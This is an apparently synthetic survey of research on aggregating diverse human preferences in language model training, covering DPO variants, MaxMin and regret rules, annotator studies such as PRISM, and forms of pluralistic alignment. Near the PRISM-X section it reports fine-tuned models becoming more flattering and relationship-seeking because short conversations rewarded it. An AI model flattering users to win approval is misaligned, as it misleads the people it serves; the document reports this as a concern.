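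Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that, under a linear reward model, the hidden types of preference in a population can be identified if each person chooses once among three responses, but not if each person chooses once between two. The result assumes an unlimited number of people, so it shows what could be learned from the data in principle, not how many annotators a project would need. Still, adding a third response is a small change to how feedback is collected.

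### What more information about annotators can repair

Shirali and colleagues ask how much a developer needs to know about annotators to train a model for the highest average value. They divide people into types, each with its own reward, and consider three levels of information about the annotators.

No fixed number of anonymous comparisons is always enough to determine which response has the higher average value. If everyone's values in a population are multiplied by 100, and indifferent people are added until the original population makes up 1% of the total, the average value of each response stays the same. But 99% of the choices are coin tosses, so every comparison lands within about half a percentage point of 50–50. Two populations with opposite averages can therefore produce almost identical data, and larger multiples make the data arbitrarily similar.

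Knowing which answers came from the same person partly solves this problem. If everyone in the 60–40 example is asked the same question twice, 36% will pick the first response both times if they are undecided (0.6 × 0.6), but 60% will if they are firmly divided. Subtracting the 36% expected by chance leaves 0 points if they are undecided and 24 if they are divided, and this remainder measures how much people differ. In practice, the two answers can be about different items, because a model can learn from many such pairs how one answer predicts another.

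Shirali and colleagues use this measure to correct DPO. The pooled share that prefers one response is approximately

σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap between people

where the gap is the difference in a person's rewards for the two responses. Ordinary DPO uses only the first term, as if everyone had the average gap. The correction adds the second, in which σ″ describes how σ curves. This remains an approximation, and it is poorest when people differ a lot. In their experiments a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better, which suggests that the approximation misses something.

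If the developer has a label from every type of person on every comparison, training can find the policy with the highest average value. (A policy is a rule for how likely the model is to give each response.) The method relies on a convenient property of the Bradley–Terry formula. Among comparisons on which all types happen to agree, the odds that they agree on y₂ rather than y₁ are

exp(sum over types of r(y₂) − r(y₁))

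The sum divided by the number of types is the average gap that the developer wants.

This method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. If each type is equally likely to pick either option, four types all agree on only one comparison in eight, and ten types on about one in 500. Groups A and B disagree about all three pairs of X, Y and W, so if they chose consistently, no training data would remain. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no direct method of this kind can use the contested comparisons and still guarantee finding the right policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the rewards, which uses all the data but takes more computation and storage.

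They also argue that the average is the only natural rule for combining these rewards, because comparisons don't fix a zero point. Adding the same amount to all of a group's values doesn't change any choice its members make. But under the rule that favours the worse-off group, adding 0.5 to all of B's values in the table changes the result from W to Y, and adding 1 changes it to X. Y has the highest average in all three cases.

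This is a serious objection to comparing the groups' raw rewards, but the worst-off group still matters. To identify it, the developer needs evidence besides preference comparisons, such as ratings on a scale with fixed meanings. Averaging rewards has a milder form of the same weakness. It assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everybody, so it treats someone who chooses very consistently as caring a lot, when they may only be paying attention.

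### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed the best-known method for favouring the group that does worst. It trains a reward model for each group and then trains the language model to maximise

the smallest value, over groups g, of: average reward for g − penalty for moving away from the original model

The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to score well. If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method can infer them by clustering annotators who make similar choices. In a small experiment on film reviews, one simulated group wanted positive text and the other wanted concise text, and the trained model's text was both. The result is encouraging, but the task was fairly easy because a review can be both short and positive. In the table, by contrast, no response is best for both A and B.

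Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a similar idea without reward models. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) says that such methods minimise the largest training loss of any group. But a group may have the highest loss because its members disagree with each other the most, not because it is the worst served.

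Both methods depend on measuring each group's preferences well, and Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF struggles to do this when a group is small. When they repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities, the minority's score fell. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect whichever group is worst off, but it estimates what a small group wants only from that group's few comparisons.

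Their alternative lets groups share part of the reward model:

reward for group g = φ(response) · B w_g

Here φ turns a response into a list of numbers, B picks out a small set of traits such as brevity or correctness, and w_g is how much group g cares about each trait. The rewards are partially pooled, because everyone's comparisons help to learn B while each group has its own w_g.

They tested it on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, with simulated groups in both. In the mathematics task the majority mostly wanted short answers, the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations, and both gave some weight to correctness. The table gives the minority's average score:

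| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

SharedRep did better than MaxMin on reviews at every minority share, and on mathematics when the minority was small. The largest gain was when the minority supplied 5% of the data. There, SharedRep's responses won 25% of the time against those of a model trained on the true rewards, compared with 5% for MaxMin's. MaxMin did better when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the mathematics data. This makes sense if sharing traits helps a group with little data but hurts a group that has enough of its own.

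The mathematics scores are also erratic. Under MaxMin, the minority group did worse when it made up 5% of the data than when it made up 1%, and SharedRep's score was highest when the minority was smallest. The reported margins of error are only 0.002 to 0.004, so they evidently don't include variation between training runs. The smaller differences in the table may therefore mean little.

Mukherjee and colleagues also derive a bound in which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That seems too optimistic for the smallest groups. A million comparisons from other people may show that people care about brevity, but only a small group's own members can show how much that group cares about it.

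Brodkey and colleagues reach a more cautious result, a guarantee for each group whose error depends on how many comparisons come from that group. For a group with 1% of the population, a guarantee as accurate as the one for the whole population takes about 100 times as many comparisons overall. Their method, GLHF, extends Nash learning by giving users different mixtures of responses according to their groups, which can overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This means the group got roughly 93% of the value of its own best mixture, up from 78%. But the developer must know which groups each user belongs to, and a model that gives everyone the same response can't use this method.

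### Regret, and what each rule costs

Another way to protect groups is to compare each one's outcome with the best it could have had. The difference is the group's regret:

regret of g = average reward for g under its own best policy − average reward for g under the shared policy

A min-max regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. For groups A and B, the largest regret is 0.65 with X, 0.2 with Y and 0.35 with W, so the rule chooses Y. Adding a constant to all of B's values doesn't change B's regret, because the value of B's best outcome shifts by the same amount. The rule therefore doesn't depend on where each group's zero point is set, but comparing the groups' regrets still requires a unit of reward to mean the same for both.

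Chidambaram and colleagues turn this into a training method for cases where nobody has recorded the groups:

1. Estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each hidden type, based on that person's choices.
2. Train one language model per type, giving each annotator's data a weight equal to that probability, and repeat both steps until they settle.
3. Train a single shared model on everybody's data.
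4. Measure each type's regret, increase the weight of the types with the most regret, and continue training.

The rules have these effects on the two groups, measured against each group's favourite response:

| Rule | Choice | Loss to each member of A | Loss to each member of B | Choice if B shrinks to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority or Borda | X | 0 | 0.65 | X |
| Highest average | Y | 0.2 | 0.05 | X |
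| Smallest worst regret | Y | 0.2 | 0.05 | Y |
| Best worst-group value | W | 0.35 | 0 | W |

Choosing the option with the highest average stops protecting group B once B falls below 25% of the population, because X then has the highest average and gives B nothing. Regret and worst-group rules protect small groups because they don't take group size into account, but they can impose a large total loss on everyone else. If B were one person in 1,000, moving from Y to W would take 0.15 from each of the other 999 people to give that person 0.05.

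Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe methods that allow choices between these extremes. The methods use weighted p-means, a family of averages controlled by a parameter p. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lowering p gives more weight to whoever has least. In the example, Y stays ahead of W until p falls to about −15, so someone can care a great deal about the worse-off group and still choose Y. The paper also proposes preparing a small portfolio of policies that covers many values of p, so that people can compare actual policies before committing to a value.

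Poor measurement affects the rules differently. A worst-group rule responds to the lowest estimate, which may be low by chance. If ten groups all value a response at 0.6 and the estimates have a standard error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.45 on average. The developer then trains the model to help a group that only appears worst off because of noise.

Regret can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving a small group too little influence. Chidambaram and colleagues calculate a type's regret from the model trained for that type. If a small group has supplied so little data that training has barely changed its model, its estimated regret will be close to zero, and the group will have little influence on the result. With averaging, errors about a small group barely change the total, so a developer may never notice them. Borda needs no estimate for any group because it doesn't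 distinguish between groups.

### Choosing whose feedback to pay for

Better rules for combining preferences can't make up for missing data, so a developer might spend more of the labelling budget on people whose preferences the data represent badly. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (October 2026), Ding, Gao and colleagues study the case where a language model predicts most people's preferences and the developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons. Their method, WAPA, chooses which comparisons people label.

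Each person has a utility, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for their preferences. Buying a label reduces that comparison's error to zero. The value of buying a label for person i is approximately

expected reduction in error × wᵢ × (utility of i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer sets wᵢ, for instance to count members of a target group twice. With ρ = 1, everyone's improvements count equally apart from those weights. A lower ρ gives more weight to improvements for people whom the labels currently represent badly. At ρ = −5, an improvement for someone at 77% utility counts about 1.8 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 90%.

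The main experiments used collections of fictional user profiles with synthetic preferences, and the target group was a random tenth of the profiles. With "human" labels for 20% of comparisons, the African collection had these average utilities:

| How the labels were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| At random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
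| WAPA, equal weights and ρ = 1 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, target counted twice and ρ = −5 | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Giving the target group priority raised its utility by four points and lowered everyone else's only slightly. The worst-served tenth lost a little in three of the four main collections, because the target group wasn't especially badly served already. Others lost more without the low ρ. With ρ = 1, counting the target group twice put over a third of the budget toward a tenth of the people. Lowering ρ to −5 then restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to the worst-served tenth.

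The method has no data on a group's real preferences before it buys labels, so it estimates where the predictions are wrong by comparing them with those of three other language models. If all four models reproduce the same stereotype about a group, their predictions will match, and the method will spend little of the budget on the people whose labels are most needed.

Ding and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting labels. With the target group counted twice and ρ = −5, WAPA achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement in average utility that a developer would get by replacing all the AI labels with true ones. No rival method achieved more than 59%, though WAPA's lead in utility was only 0.3 to 0.5 points.

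The priorities themselves had much less effect on the trained models. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the settings, no measure of utility changed by more than 0.13 points for people whose data were in the training set. The target group's four-point gain in the labels almost vanished after training. One likely reason is that the group was a random tenth of profiles, with no distinctive preferences for a model to learn. A real minority with distinct views might keep more of the gain.

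## Experiments on whose feedback shapes a language model

Ding and colleagues' target group was fictional, so their result doesn't settle whether feedback from real groups leaves a mark on a model. Experiments with real people bear on three separate claims:

1. Groups rate the same responses differently.
2. Models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently.
3. Some users are better or worse served as a result.

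Evidence that two groups rate responses differently does not show that training on their feedback produces different models, or that users would notice any difference between the models. For example, if group B rates every response one point higher than group A does, training on either group's comparisons will produce the same model.

### How differently the groups rated

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the first two claims. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 5,475 ratings of each quality, about three per response. The responses came from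 a model without safety filters, which was sometimes instructed to answer as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

People who rated the same response gave different ratings in 85% of cases. The differences between groups were much smaller. The paper describes them as percentages, such as men rating responses 18% less toxic than women did, but these figures are odds ratios, which sound bigger than they are. The last column converts them into a more familiar form:

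| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | Share of the group agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
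| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

These seven were the only statistically significant results among 70 comparisons, and chance alone would produce three or four. Most of the seven are strong enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, though the conservatives' rating of emotional awareness (p = 0.01) is borderline. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly in any comparison. The first claim holds here, but the gaps are modest.

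### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. They repeated the training on seven starting models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

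Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, but none carried over to the other quality. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

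Repeating the training on seven starting models makes the result look more secure than it is, because every repetition uses the same sample of people. Only 138 participants were Black, which makes at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and a different 138 people might have produced a different gap. Splitting the raters at random and comparing the resulting models would show how large a gap can arise by chance. Orlikowski and colleagues included a control like this for label prediction by shuffling the groups, but Ali and colleagues' design has no equivalent.

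Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generous rating alone can't explain this, because it doesn't change which response a person prefers. Perhaps these groups valued different things in a response, and their models learned those things well but lost points because GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness by different criteria. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 responses, but this doesn't show whether the participants would have. Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models given no profile match White annotators better than Black ones, so it would be rash to conclude that Black participants' feedback made the models worse.

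The participants were not asked to try the models trained on their ratings, so the study tentatively supports the second claim and doesn't test the third.

### Rater identity against technical choices

The same study varied how the ratings became training data. It compared the five-point scale with three-point and two-point versions, tried five ways of handling disagreement, and compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and favours those that beat the sample's average. In each row below, the first option gave the better score:

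| What changed | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Five-point scale or two-point | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or the majority rating | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | Toxicity | 0.203 |
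| DPO or GRPO, training on both qualities | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| DPO or GRPO, training on both qualities | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |
| DPO on toxicity alone or on both qualities | Toxicity | 0.084 |

Most of the technical choices had a larger effect than who gave the ratings. But the size of each effect depends on which options the researchers compared, and some groups disagree with each other more than men and women do. Technical choices also affect how well the training achieves something most people want, while the choice of raters determines whose standard it follows. A small effect from the choice of raters can therefore matter more to the people concerned.

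The most quoted result is that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did (by 0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. The other strategies suggest a duller explanation:

| Handling of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity | Approximate number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 | 1,761 |
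| Majority rating | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 | 260 |

The unanimous set did worst, and it was tiny. Majority voting barely beat using one person's rating, which makes sense because three people choosing among five options often give three different answers. The study broke such ties at random, so the "majority" was often one person. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, with a third of the labels, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the results. Averaging also produces a single label per response, though a dissenting rating still affects it. Using all the information about how toxic people found a response seems to help. A lower toxicity score doesn't show whether the outvoted raters got what they wanted.

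The scale comparison has a similar flaw, because the two-point version dropped every neutral rating, which left it with less data. The GRPO comparison is harder to interpret, because GRPO learns from a model's new responses, which no participant had rated, but the paper's formula for the reward starts from a human rating.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two larger datasets record who gave each piece of feedback. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to talk with chatbots about subjects they chose, and encouraged them to bring up values and controversies. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta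 in which people choose the best of four responses.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Recruited through | Prolific | A data-labelling platform |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People who judged the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |
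| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | US and UK (473 people) | All five countries (2,215 people) |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool, which contains a wide range of people, from a representative pool, which roughly matches the make-up of a population. PRISM aimed for representative samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US. Elsewhere it aimed for diversity, with 33 further national studies and similar quotas for each region of the world. All participants spoke English, and the pool leans White, Western and educated, so an average over all 1,500 people is not an estimate of world opinion.

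In PRISM, the ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this is noise, since random samples of 100 people were too small to separate the top ten models reliably. Some of it may come from what people talked about, because the ranking also changed between controversial and open-ended conversations. However, Kirk and colleagues found cases where people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, but preferred different answers.

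PRISM also includes a simulation that bears on the third claim. The researchers repeatedly drew a small group of participants, used its ratings to pick one of the 21 models, and checked how everybody else had rated that model. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 White Americans picked models that suited the US sample slightly better on average but suited non-White participants worse. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others. The simulation is good evidence that who chooses a model affects how well it suits others, but it involved no training, so it can't show how those people's feedback would have changed a model.

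### Preferences that nobody gets to express

Changing the annotators has little effect if the responses they see are all similar. Zhang and colleagues examined this with a separate survey by the polling company YouGov of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from Community Alignment's five countries. For everyday prompts, participants chose between responses written to reflect different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who has suffered a loss. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

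People's choices covered the whole range in every country. Nearly all the English responses from 21 language models fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained 41% of the human scores.

That contrast is probably somewhat too strong. Participants could also pick an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model, and the main analysis leaves out those choices, so it drops many cases where people liked what models usually write. Each person's score also comes from only about seven prompts per dimension, so somebody who chose at random could easily look traditional or secular. There is stronger evidence that the models' responses are narrow. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one favoured survival values 30% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses that "represent diverse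 values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

A further experiment tested whether this narrow range of responses affects training. GPT-4o replaced the annotators and always chose the response that best fitted one value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses expressed the chosen value better than the starting model only about half the time, no better than chance. With more varied responses, they did so roughly 70% to 90% of the time. Real annotators would choose less consistently than GPT-4o did, so a few people with traditional values in a mixed pool are unlikely to shift a model trained on the original responses.

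Community Alignment therefore uses varied responses. Its annotators may still express preferences that PRISM's could not, even where the two pools contain similar people.

### Combining rewards from separate countries

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) kept the groups fixed and changed the rule for combining their rewards. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. For each country, a small model predicted how people there would answer a survey question. A language model, Gemma 2B, then estimated or ranked the popularity of the answers. Each country's predictor returned a reward, and a central server combined the rewards without seeing any country's data.

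The server used the average reward, the lowest, the highest, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. If two countries have past scores of 0.5 and 0.6, for instance, their weights are 73% and 27%. Srewa and colleagues measured the average score, the score of the worst-served country, and a fairness index:

fairness index = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the countries' scores / their mean)²)

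In the ranking task, one set of results used a score for putting answers in the same places as a country's own ranking, with more credit for the top places:

| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

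The adaptive rule had the best average score and the best fairness index, but the plain-average rule did slightly better for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion reports that the adaptive rule had the highest worst-group score, 0.61, but that figure is its average score. The lowest-reward rule, which is meant to protect the worst-off, helped them least of the four rules. These differences are small and reported without margins of error, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

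The rules were often indistinguishable on the task of estimating shares. One reason is that the adaptive rule switches to a plain average whenever the fairness index reaches 0.9, and the index was 0.99 under every rule on several measures.

The index measures only how equal the countries' scores are, so two countries that both score 0.1 get a perfect 1, while scores of 0.9 and 0.6 get 0.96. In the study, when the reward was for getting a country's ranking exactly right, all four rules had a fairness index of 1.00 on that measure, with an average score of at most 0.29. The experiment shows that the choice of rule can change how well a model fits predicted national opinion. It involved no users, and guessing poll results is very different from answering someone's question.

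### Traits passed on through neutral conversations

Feedback might also give a model annotators' traits that are unrelated to the task. If British annotators' preferences in conversations about recipes moved a model slightly towards British opinions on politics, a developer would probably not notice.

A small exploratory experiment used PRISM's open-ended conversations to test whether models pick up the opinions of the country their feedback comes from. It trained four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 comparisons by people from one country (the US, the UK, Chile or Mexico), and then gave them international survey questions. None matched its own country's opinions reliably better than other countries'. The American and British versions differed slightly in style, such as how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier could tell their texts apart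 only 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing given how much its accuracy varied. With one small model and one training run per country, the experiment can't rule out that feedback transfers a country's opinions, and even the differences in style may come from random variation in training.

### Whether users are better served

The best evidence on users comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after DPO on all the PRISM feedback. The third also learned a short list of numbers for each person from that person's own feedback. The fourth had a written description of the user in its prompt.

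Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the standard one and to the one with the description. Training on each person's own feedback added surprisingly little benefit over training on everyone's. A typical participant made only 19 comparisons, which isn't much to learn from. The model trained on everyone's feedback could also pick up some differences between people indirectly, because people with different preferences tend to ask about different things.

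Extra training on a diverse pool's feedback produced a model that members of the pool preferred. It is unclear whether the pool's diversity contributed to this preference, because no model was trained on feedback from a narrow pool of the same size. The fine-tuned models were also wordier, more flattering and more likely to try to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in conversations lasting a few minutes, but Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. Users who prefer a flattering model also aren't necessarily better served by it.

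The team also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted each person's judgements far less accurately than was possible given how consistent that person was. This is a reason for caution about the other experiments here that use a language model as judge, because such a judge may be good enough to show that one training method beats another but still miss how groups' preferences differ.

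None of these studies trained models on different groups' feedback and then had members of each group use them. Ali and colleagues trained such models but did not test them with users, while the participants in PRISM-X used models that were not trained on separate groups' feedback. Combining the two designs would test the third claim directly. For example, women and men could each try a model trained on women's feedback and one trained on men's, without knowing which was which.

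### The annotators behind commercial models

All this evidence comes from research models. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis by Chalkidis which found that after 2022 developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training. Older releases also gave little information. Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, according to Zhang and colleagues, but doesn't identify who made each choice.

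Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank report that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public preference datasets that keep individual answers, and that error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Outsiders usually can't find out how often a commercial model's annotators disagreed, which groups they came from, or whose choices prevailed.

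## A range of values or one aggregated preference

A developer who knew exactly who its annotators were, and what each of them preferred, would still have to decide how the model should behave when they disagree. Fitting one reward to everyone's choices gives the model a single preference to follow. The alternative is pluralistic alignment, which means training or designing AI systems to serve people with differing values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

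1. Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The Overton window is the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable.)
2. Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
3. Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a stated population would.

### One question and three tests

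Suppose a town is thinking of banning cars from its centre. Of its residents, 60% want a full ban, 30% want a ban at weekends only, and 10% want no ban. Someone asks a chatbot what the town should do. Each of these models passes one test and fails the other two:

| What the model does | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explains all three views and refuses to argue for just one | Pass | Fail | Fail |
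| Recommends the full ban, but argues well for another view on request | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Picks one view at random, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and ignores requests | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A single model could pass the Overton and steerable tests by explaining all three views unless the user asks for one of them. Combining Overton with distributional pluralism is harder, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge, because a response to a given question has to contain either every view or only one.

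Overton pluralism seems clearly better for advice. With random answers, one user in ten would hear that the ban is a bad idea, without being told that 90% of residents want some kind of ban. An Overton response can also mention the 60–30–10 split, so the user learns how common each view is. Random answers make more sense for a researcher who wants to simulate a survey and will collect hundreds of answers.

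Ordinary training can improve one form of pluralism while damaging another. Sorensen and colleagues found that language models usually matched the public's survey answers less well after being trained to follow instructions or preferences. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake (2024) argues that this was not simply a loss of diversity, because the trained models wrote longer responses that covered several of the answers the original model would have given separately. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model specifically to cover several answers in one response.

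*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works available by October 2026 and sets out what would count as evidence for each form. An Overton claim needs two measures: coverage, the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity, the share of the views presented that people hold. A response that gives the three real views on the car ban and invents three more has 100% coverage but 50% validity. The result also depends on who defines "reasonable". If the developer requires 15% support, the test excludes the view of the residents who want no ban, and a response that omits it gets full marks.

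A claim about steering needs evidence that the model's predictions moved closer to the group's real answers, because predictions can change without becoming more accurate. Suppose the town's pensioners split 50–30–20, and someone asks a model to predict their answers. If the model starts from the town's 60–30–10 and shifts to 10–30–60, the direction is correct, since pensioners are less keen on the ban. But the shift is too large, and the Manhattan distance from their real answers grows from 0.2 to 0.8.

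Distances can also fail to show that a prediction leaves out a minority. Predictions of 50–30–20 and 60–40–0 are both 0.2 away from the residents' real split, but the second omits the answer that one resident in ten gave. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting how a model treats uncommon answers as well as its overall distance.

### Naming the reference population

The 60–30–10 split describes the town's residents. Suppose an equal number of people drive in from nearby villages, and they split 10–30–60. The split among everyone who uses the centre is then 35–30–35. A model that matches the residents perfectly would be off by 25 percentage points on two of the three answers for this wider population, so whether it "reflects public opinion" depends on which population the developer means.

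Wu and Bodhwani want anyone who claims pluralism to name the reference population, which may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Success with one doesn't imply success with another. In their hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second correctly predicts the overall figure of 50%, even though it is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

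Only 29 of the 70 works specified both a form of pluralism and a reference population backed by real human data. Some of the other 41 came from neighbouring fields where this was not the goal, so they should not all be counted as failures. A more informative gap is that no eligible study of Overton pluralism checked whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or demographic group.

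In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) describes three rival meanings of "the public" in AI research: people who use a system, people who answer polls or join studies, and anyone who chooses to report a problem. Which meaning researchers choose can reverse the result. At a workshop Dai organised, one speaker presented polls in which users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI and a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Recruiting study participants has its own bias, since typical pay of up to $10 an hour is below the minimum wage in 30 US states.

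Survey answers also reflect a reference population's values at one point in time. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated people whose assistants keep a record of their past values and pull them back towards those values. When circumstances changed, a strong pull stopped people from adapting. The simulation assumes that assistants influence users in this way and doesn't measure how strong the influence is, but the result is still a reason to repeat a survey rather than train on one year's answers indefinitely.

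### Building a population's answer from its groups

Repeating surveys for every question and country is expensive. In September 2026, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, proposed a way to estimate a population's answers without any survey data on opinions. It works as follows:

1. A language model chooses which attributes matter for the question. It always uses age and gender, and can add education, religion and ethnicity.
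2. The program combines the attributes into groups and estimates each group's share of the population from public statistics. If 10% of people are women over 65, 40% of people have degrees and 30% have no religion, it estimates that 1.2% are women over 65 with a degree and no religion (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.3). The language model then removes combinations it considers implausible.
3. For each remaining group, the model invents a typical member and writes one to three opinions that such a person might hold.
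4. A language model predicts how likely someone with each opinion is to choose each survey answer. The program averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

The multiplication assumes that the attributes are independent, which is wrong wherever older people are more religious or less likely to have degrees. On average, the method used 32 groups and 88 opinions per question in each country.

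Wu and colleagues tested it on 2,088 questions from international surveys covering 131 countries. They compared it with asking a model to answer as someone from the country, and with Modular Pluralism, which averages the predictions of models trained on text from different communities. They also removed parts of their own method to see what each contributed. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match:

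| Model predicting the answers | Country only | Modular Pluralism | Full method | No demographic groups | One opinion per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.322 | 0.329 | 0.287 | 0.302 | 0.306 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.418 | 0.337 | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.391 | 0.355 | 0.268 | 0.306 | 0.385 |
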